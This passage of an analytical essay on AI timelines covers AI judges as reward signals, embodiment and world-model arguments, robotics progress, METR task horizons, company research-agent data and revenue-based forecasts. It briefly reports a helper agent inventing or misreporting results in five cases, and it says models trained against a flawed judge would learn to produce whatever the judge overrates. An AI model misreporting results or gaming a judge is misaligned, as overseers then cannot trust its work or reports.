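Developers may be able to use another model as the judge, perhaps with a rubric (a list of criteria to score). The shadow evaluations give this idea some support. An AI reviewer never accepted the agents' drafts in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable judge of this kind could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have looked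 just as accurate. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. A model trained against such a judge would probably learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes learning from demonstrations instead, but for many jobs nobody has recorded any.

Developers could also divide an open-ended job into parts that a program can check. Models can combine skills learned on short tasks to do longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can build such combinations if the model has first learned the separate skills. But in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, partial credit alone left the rate of complete solutions below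 0.01%, and the model mastered the puzzles only after the reward switched to complete solutions. A company could likewise check a manager's budgets and schedules with a program and still lack a quick test of whether the project was worth doing.

General habits, such as noticing a mistake and trying something else, might also carry over. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so". This fits the idea of a general reasoning habit, but the evidence is indirect. In the shadow evaluations, agents showed the habit on a small scale. One agent found a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its result. The researchers found five cases of a helper agent inventing or misreporting results, and the lead agents had caught all five. But the agents did not apply the same scrutiny to the project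 as a whole, even after their own reviewers had repeatedly rejected it.

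## Whether general intelligence needs a body and a childhood

Nobody has to touch anything to prove a theorem or write a program. Some researchers think this helps explain why models have become so good at both, and that much of human intelligence depends on physical experience that models lack. They may mean any of three things:

- A system cannot be generally intelligent without a body to act with (the body claim).
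- It needs a model of how the physical world behaves, and text cannot supply one (the world-model claim).
- Whatever intelligence requires, AI will not transform the economy without capable robots (the robot claim).

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If a program learned everyday physics from video, that would count against the body claim but not the world-model claim. Someone who thinks chatbots already understand the world can still hold the robot claim, because chatbots cannot do physical work such as laying bricks.

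### Skilled coping and robots without maps

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that general intelligence needs a body. He was criticizing programs that stored facts as symbols and reasoned about them by rules. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that everyday skill, which he called skilled coping, doesn't consist of following rules. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, while an experienced one responds to how the road looks and the car feels. Dreyfus also argued that a program with a million facts would still have no way to pick out the relevant ones, since any rule about relevance needs another rule for when to apply it. In his view, people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and culture already make some things matter to them.

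Neural networks also respond without explicit rules, and Dreyfus later accepted that some of his objections did not apply to them. He still thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body. Language models are at least a partial counterexample. They usually pick out what is relevant in a conversation, although they learned to do so from text written by people with bodies. Dreyfus could have called this borrowed understanding, but borrowed understanding would not delay automation if it were good enough for the work.

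The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view through engineering. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot should use the world as its own model and keep no detailed internal copy. He built robots in layers, each linking sensors to movement. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks wanted to start with simple, complete creatures and work up. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense and move well, but much less time to add language and reason, so he expected language and reason to be fairly simple once the rest was in place.

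In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks concedes that language models succeeded without the grounding in experience that everyone had thought necessary. He recalls that Alan Turing, in a 1948 paper, considered a machine that would roam the countryside and learn for itself, but judged it too hard to build at the time. Turing also doubted in that paper that a machine could learn languages, because this seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. The claim that intelligence needs a body has therefore already failed for language, an ability its defenders would have expected it to cover.

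### What children learn by acting

The developmental version of the argument starts from how children learn. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Infants get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language by listening to it. But they learn to walk by trial and error, through rolling and crawling, and do not at first imitate adults' movements.

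A classic 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that action matters even for vision. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around. Both saw much the same things, but only the active kittens learned to guide their movements by sight. The passive ones caught up within days once they could move freely, so they needed some experience of moving themselves, but not much.

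Children also seem to start with some expectations. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born expecting objects to hold together, move on continuous paths and not pass through one another, and expecting agents to pursue goals. Experimenters test for these expectations by measuring how long infants look at events that violate them. Psychologists disagree about how much is inborn, and Dupoux and colleagues attribute infants' surprise at impossible events to learning by observation.

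If Spelke is right, evolution supplied part of what a child knows, and developers might supply it to a system through its design or earlier training. That would weaken the case for an artificial childhood in one respect. Dupoux and colleagues propose something like this, with an outer process modelled on evolution that sets the system's starting state. But they also want the system to choose when to watch and when to act, which engineers now decide for it.

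### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are therefore superb at perceiving and moving but rather bad at abstract thought, which is where machines overtake them first. Perception and movement also feel effortless, so people underestimate their difficulty and cannot write down how they work.

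The explanation is a reason to expect capable robots after capable chatbots, but we can't infer from it how long after. The age of a skill shows how much time evolution had to refine it, and engineers may need far less. Moravec himself wrote in 1999 that a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities would exist by 2040. Erdil applies the paradox to the computing power AI workers will need, which is a question about running costs.

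### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the world-model claim. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His argument has four steps:

1. A young child takes in as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text, and learns from it how objects behave.
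2. The method that works for text, predicting the next word, does not work for video.
3. A system should therefore predict an abstract description of what happens next, leaving out details that nobody could predict.
4. If those predictions take actions into account, the system can plan in situations it has never met.

LeCun's arithmetic for the opening step has changed. In the version that Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, wrote down, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each of two million optic nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second:

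16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

Ten trillion tokens of text at two bytes each come to 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has seen over 50 times as much. By mid-2026 LeCun put both totals at about 10^14 bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He had raised the text to 30 trillion tokens and cut the assumed flow from the eyes to 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of the earlier rate. The multiplication is right in both versions, but the child's fiftyfold advantage disappears in the second. The lower rate is more plausible, because in 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues extrapolated from guinea pigs that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes.

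Neither total measures how much a child learns. Most of what the eyes send repeats the moment before, while a textbook condenses the work of many people. LeCun considers the repetition useful because a system can learn regularities from it. But according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, people upload 15,000 hours of video to YouTube in about 30 minutes. Developers already have plenty of visual data, so the obstacle must be the method, or the fact that a child chooses what to look at and touch.

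Rich sensory experience might also help explain why people can learn from far fewer words than models need, but so might inborn structure or a better way of learning.

The steps about prediction are stronger. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, because there are only tens of thousands of them. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what comes into view, and a model that tries to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In simplified form, training reduces the

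distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

where x is the scene now, a is an action and y is the scene afterwards. The encoder E turns a scene into a list of numbers, and P predicts the later list from the earlier one. If someone drops a bottle, the encoder can keep the fall and ignore where each droplet lands. The encoder could also cheat by giving every scene the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect and useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to driving, explains that researchers prevent this "collapse" with extra training terms that keep information in the representation. To plan, the system tries out actions in its model and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

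LeCun adds that language models cannot plan like this and must be trained for every situation. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make that claim harder to defend, though the games in that test are much more orderly than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

He still held this view in September 2026, when he said in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul the next month that understanding the real world is harder than understanding language, which "turns out to be easy." His evidence was that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and no car has reached Level 5, the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could.

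AMI's results are still early. LeCun says its video models detect when something impossible happens on screen, but Tech Times reported that May preprints from his circle found current models brittle. The company's first intended uses are industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. LeCun told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that machines will undoubtedly match people in every domain some day, after "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He also said that a new idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry. His view is therefore compatible with human-level AI arriving at any time from the early 2030s to the 2050s.

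### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from, so companies have to record physical activity themselves. The start-up Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, according to *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Five months later it had more than 500,000 hours, about 31 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. Robots still learn much less efficiently than children, but gathering their training data need not take years, because thousands of people can record at once.

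Generalist trained its newer model on data from devices that people wore while they worked, then added about an hour of robot data for each task. *GEN-1* (2026) reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the earlier model and 19% for a version without the general training. These are the company's own figures for tasks it selected, and it says that others fell short. Even 99% may not be enough for housework, because a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time.

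Homes are harder than workbenches because each one is different. Physical Intelligence, another start-up, designed its 2025 model π0.5 to work in homes it had not seen, and called it "far from perfect". The model was trained on about 400 hours of data from the kind of mobile robot used in the tests, plus data from other robots and the web. It succeeded 83% of the time on tests that the company labels in-distribution, so the rate could be lower with less familiar objects and instructions. When the company trained the model without data from stationary robots in many other homes, it followed 66% of instructions instead of 86%.

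A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported "first signs" that a model could recombine its skills. The model used kitchen appliances that were new to it and folded laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. It could also be fragile. In an early air fryer test, its success rate rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

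Brooks thinks that humanoid robots are learning from the wrong data. He argues that learning from raw data worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record each of them in a form that kept what people need, but that nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 in each fingertip, and video captures nothing they sense. He cites an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and four times as long when her fingertips were numbed. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, and he calls it fantasy to expect that a humanoid will be able to do any manual job as well as a person within decades.

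The match experiment also shows that someone with no practice at working without fingertip touch can still do a delicate task slowly. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed a "robot Olympics" of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025, about three months after Brooks endorsed the idea, Physical Intelligence announced in a post named after the robot Olympics that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. However, the company had trained its model further on those tasks, and Brooks's complaint is that robot hands do one practised task well but generalise badly. Holson notes that folding T-shirts, a favourite demonstration, needs little touch or precision. Brooks makes clear that he sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

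Self-driving cars need no dexterity, and they have spread faster. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates for each city that add up to at least 3,600 cars. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that the company operates in 15 cities and has had fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023. LeCun is right that this is not Level 5, since the cars stay within set areas and do not yet serve Los Angeles airport. But a taxi service can replace drivers one city at a time without reaching Level 5.

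The robot claim also depends on hardware. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that machines moving real loads cannot keep shrinking as chips have. Brooks thinks they might be four times larger than necessary, so their price could eventually fall to a quarter of today's. Mass production might cut costs further, but a company has to build each robot rather than copy it in seconds like a program.

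### How much physical experience is dispensable

The world-model claim has become less convincing as language models have improved. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. By 2023, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Text evidently contains more physical knowledge than he thought, though describing what happens to an object is easier than controlling it.

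Robotics gives some evidence that knowledge learned without a body carries over to action. Physical Intelligence built its robot model π0.7 on Gemma3, a Google language model with four billion parameters, and added a smaller network to produce the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. LeCun's former group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video and then only 62 hours of robot video. The model could then plan simple pick-and-place tasks in laboratories it had not seen. This result supports LeCun's view that text is not the best source, but it counts against the claim that general intelligence needs a body, since nearly all of the model's learning came from watching.

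The strongest evidence against the simple form of the body claim comes from people with disabilities. Children who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they learn to talk and reason. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became a successful author. Many children with severe spinal muscular atrophy never crawl or walk, and their intelligence is generally normal. These cases show that neither sight nor normal movement is essential, and that the quantity of sensory data matters much less than LeCun's comparison suggests. They don't show that a mind could develop with no physical experience, because all of these people have some senses and a brain that evolved in moving animals.

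None of this affects the robot claim. The usual reply to that claim is that remote work needs no body. An AI that fully automated remote work would meet most definitions of AGI. How much the economy could then grow depends on the physical tasks that remain. People could do some of them under an AI's direction, and AI engineers could work on better robots, but somebody would still have to build and test those robots.

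## What growing task horizons do and do not show

The best-known evidence of rapid AI progress on non-physical work is a chart by METR. It shows the length of the tasks each new AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length has doubled every few months. People who expect transformative AI soon often extend the line to tasks that take a person a year. Most sceptics accept that the line is rising but doubt that it measures the ability to do a job.

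### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first set had 170, ranging from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours.
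2. People who know the field, but not the particular project, do the tasks while METR times them. For tasks that nobody has completed under timing, METR estimates how long a person would take.
3. Each model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR finds the 80% horizon by reading off the length at which the curve passes 80%.

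| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

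The values up to Opus 4.5 come from the 228-task version of the test that METR (2026) released in January. It gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, METR published another version with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that, on this version, Astra's horizon was about a working week and the doubling time was 3.6 months.

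The recent values are very uncertain. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can no longer tell where it would start to fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the very wide interval for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The longer tasks added in November should raise that limit, but it is uncertain by how much.

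Equal multiples of the horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed this range of similar difficulty during 2023 and 2024, which may exaggerate growth in those years but cannot explain the later growth from about an hour to several days.

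### From a horizon to automation

The usual extrapolation is simple. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a 40-hour week. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow 50-fold in about 20 months and reach a year in mid-2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would get there in early 2030. To conclude that AI could then do all remote work, one has to assume that:

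1. METR's tasks represent real work.
2. A 50% success rate is good enough.
3. The trend continues.
4. A model with some finite horizon, such as a year, can do a whole job.

The trend has continued for seven years, which is a better record than most forecasts have. But the task horizon will probably take longer to double once growth in training compute slows.

It is harder to say how long a horizon a model needs to automate a job. An accountant may keep a job for ten years, but the work consists largely of tasks that take hours or days. If someone could describe each task fully in advance, a horizon of a week might cover most of the job. METR's tasks come with such descriptions, but the accountant's depend on what she learned about the client last year, and a model that starts every task afresh might fail them however long its horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress;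 Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the original study provided little evidence about when AGI would arrive, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has sped up since, so the evidence against those forecasts is now weaker, but the ability to complete long tasks is still not enough to show that a model can do a whole job.

### Reliability

A model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon. That success rate can be good enough when someone can check the result quickly and try again. It is much less useful when checking takes as long as doing the work, or when a single mistake does serious harm.

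Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

A model has an 80% chance of success on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, and a 99% chance only on tasks about 1/69 as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on 35-minute tasks.

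Measured reliability has been worse than Ord's model predicts. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was therefore 0.09 times the 50% horizon, whereas Ord's model predicts 0.32 times, or about an hour and a half. Part of the difference could be noise, since METR had few long tasks.

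The simple model may also be too generous, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An AI system may always solve one five-hour task and never solve another, and it may fail some 20-minute tasks every time. An 80% horizon therefore means that the system succeeds in about 80% of attempts across tasks of that length, not that it has an 80% chance on each task. An employer who learned which tasks the system can do could get much better results by assigning it only those, but full automation requires it to do the others too.

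Even so, requiring high reliability need not delay automation for long if horizons at all reliability levels grow at the same rate. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes 3.4 doublings, or about a year at the current pace. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. The delay would last decades only if high-reliability horizons grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon.

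### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

Two AI companies have published evidence of this kind about their own work. OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), examined requests that its research staff had made to coding agents during their work. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, excluding requests whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

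A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November, shows faster improvement. Between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied greatly by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

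The writer Ramez Naam compares such data with METR's chart. In September, he noted that OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without help, and he estimated their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes. In November, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he put it at 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on a single period of data in a chart released with the company's Gemini Argon model.

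Naam then estimates what METR's test would show for the same companies' models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results are 33 times his earlier figure for OpenAI and 41 times his earlier figure for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours. He concludes that the chart badly misrepresents what AI can do at work, and he argues from the same evidence that AI is far from able to sustain its own improvement.

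### Why the two kinds of horizon differ

Some of this gap comes from the way METR and the companies define and time tasks.

METR's task times are for someone new to the project. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. A researcher who already knows the code may finish the same task much faster, and Naam says people have put the difference at up to tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own researchers and the difference is the full tenfold, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. But OpenAI does not say how well the person in its estimates knows the project.

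The measures of success differ too. METR gives the model a complete description of the task and scores the result with programs that apply fixed criteria. OpenAI relies on another AI system to judge whether a messy request succeeded. An OpenAI researcher may ask for something vague, change her mind and then correct the agent, so the attempt no longer counts as unaided, even though the agent may still have saved her hours.

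A common reply to Naam is that people give models their harder tasks. OpenAI's September report partly supports this, because researchers delegated longer and more high-level work as the year went on. If the tasks in each length range also became harder, the success rates understate how much the models improved. But researchers may also avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly, which would make the rates too high. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase.

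The gap is real despite these differences, because several of them also separate tests from jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists features that METR itself said distinguish its tasks from real ones. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed limited resources badly. METR's original study also found that models did worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

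### Freelance projects and tasks that need judgement

The Remote Labor Index tests models on complete pieces of paid work outside AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 freelance projects, including architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each on average, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each AI result with one that a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this standard as quality a paying client would accept.

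The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in late 2025. By July 2026, The Decoder reports, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Opus 4.6, the earlier leader, had scored 4.2%, although METR estimated its horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. On a METR-style curve, a model with that horizon should succeed at well over 4% of 25-hour tasks. It did not reach that rate on projects that depend on drawings, sound and a client's taste.

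The same results also count against the idea that AI is barely improving at real work. The top score grew more than sixfold in eight months, doubling about every three months, as fast as METR's horizon. It can't keep doubling for long, because it can't exceed 100% and the remaining projects are probably harder. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so an AI could master them without being able to take over a profession.

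In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a useful test is part of AI research, so the first result bears directly on whether AI can take over that research. But a count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces its first one, so it would not show any earlier improvement.

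Epoch AI obtained a similar result that month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### Whether the gap is growing

If the gap between tests and real work stays the same, it will delay automation only briefly. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings of the task horizon, or 18 months at the current pace. Even a hundredfold gap takes less than seven doublings, or two years. Naam accepts this arithmetic but replies that the gap is growing. His estimate for OpenAI rose from about 16-fold for July to 33-fold in November. The two estimates are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI revised its methods in between and Naam began adjusting the results.

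OpenAI's November figures allow a more consistent check, because they cover March and October in one series. The table uses a METR-style curve through each month's two success rates, and treats the tasks in the two ranges as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
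| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 h 15 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold in seven months. The 50% horizon inside OpenAI grew somewhat more slowly, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, although Witkin notes that the two have improved at similar rates on METR's own tasks. By this calculation, the gap is growing, especially at high reliability. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but they still failed many short ones.

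The two horizons imply very different timelines. If the 50% horizon in OpenAI's data kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working year in late 2030. At its recent pace, the 80% horizon would take about 20 years to get there, close to Erdil's date for the full automation of remote work. But that estimate is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34%, the 80% horizon would come out at 20 minutes and the wait would fall to about 11 years. If it had been 36%, the horizon would not have grown at all. Seven months of data from one company are enough to doubt that AI progress on real work is keeping up with METR's chart, but not to establish whether it is a few years behind or a few decades.

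## Revenue and productivity as measures of progress

What employers pay for AI is another check on how much real work it can do, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of test tasks. Many sceptics argue from it as follows:

1. Employers pay people trillions of dollars a year for work that needs only a computer.
2. If AI could do that work as well and more cheaply, employers would soon move much of the money to AI.
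3. AI companies earn a tiny fraction of that sum, and workers who use AI produce only modestly more.

The conclusion is that AI can't yet do most of this work. An argument for a long timeline also needs the premise that the gap will take decades to close.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that companies would spend trillions of dollars on any AI that could match office workers, who earn tens of trillions a year. He dismissed slow adoption as an explanation for AI's low revenue, calling it "cope", because companies hire people all the time and an AI with the same abilities would be easier to take on. He also said that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. The gap was closer to three, because OpenAI alone was already earning more than $10 billion a year.

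### Erdil's extrapolation

In April 2025, Ege Erdil used this kind of reasoning to make a forecast. He extended a revenue trend to the level he thought would correspond to full automation of remote work.

Erdil based the level on the 60% of US output that goes to workers and a 2020 estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Together these put US pay for such jobs at about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He then cut this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs in most other countries can be done remotely.

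He used NVIDIA's revenue for the trend. NVIDIA publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI developers. In the quarter to January 2025, the last before he wrote, its revenue was $39.3 billion, an annual rate of $157 billion. That rate would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion.

The projected date depends almost entirely on whether revenue grows exponentially or linearly. If revenue keeps doubling about once a year, it will reach the threshold in seven or eight years. But Erdil noticed that annualised revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching the threshold would take around 250 years. He thought this far too pessimistic, because he expects AI to speed up economic growth once it has automated much of the economy.

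He therefore chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third takes two, and the seventh takes eight and a half. Together, the seven doublings take about 26 years. His median of 20 years is a little shorter, and he also supports it with a separate estimate of how much computing power AI workers will need.

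Erdil's forecast depends on a slowdown being both likely and sharp. Erdil says the exact figure of 30% is not essential because any slowdown would give a timeline of several decades, but this is too strong. If the growth rate fell by 10% per doubling, the seven doublings would take about 10 years, and if it fell by 20%, about 15.

### The dot-com comparison

Erdil's main precedent for such a slowdown is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. After the dot-com boom ended, he says, growth slowed about tenfold. Their annual revenue is still less than $10 trillion. He counts that as at most two more doublings after inflation, although revenue close to $10 trillion would mean nearly three.

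The precedent shows that revenue growth can collapse while the technology keeps improving, but it doesn't establish when that should happen to AI. In 2000, $800 billion was about 2.4% of world output. The same share today would be roughly $2.8 trillion, and NVIDIA's revenue would have to double more than twice to reach it. If growth stayed very fast until then and each later doubling took a decade, NVIDIA would reach $20 trillion in the late 2050s. The comparison therefore implies a late date even if very fast growth continues for several more years.

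The dot-com boom is a single precedent, and internet companies never sold anything that could do most of their customers' jobs. Erdil himself thinks AI will eventually get past the limits that stopped the boom, because companies will reinvest what AI produces in more chips and factories. But he expects revenue growth to slow first.

### NVIDIA's revenue since the forecast

NVIDIA reported $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026 and $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October. Annualized, these are about $385 billion and $463 billion, or 5.7 and 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. The table compares the October figure with simplified versions of Erdil's three paths, each starting from the January 2025 quarter.

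| Path | Annualised revenue in October 2026 | Growth over the previous year | Reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | $530 billion | 100% | 2032 |
| Each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last | $450 billion | 71% | About 2051 |
| Rises by $20 billion each quarter | $300 billion | 37% | In about 250 years |
| Actual | $463 billion | 103% | |

Revenue has grown much faster than the straight-line projection. In the latest quarter alone, annualised revenue rose by $78 billion, almost four times the projected increase. The other two projections have not had time to diverge much, and actual revenue lies between them. The growth rate fits steady doubling better. It rose from 64% a year between January and October 2025 to 103% over the next twelve months, whereas Erdil expected it to slow.

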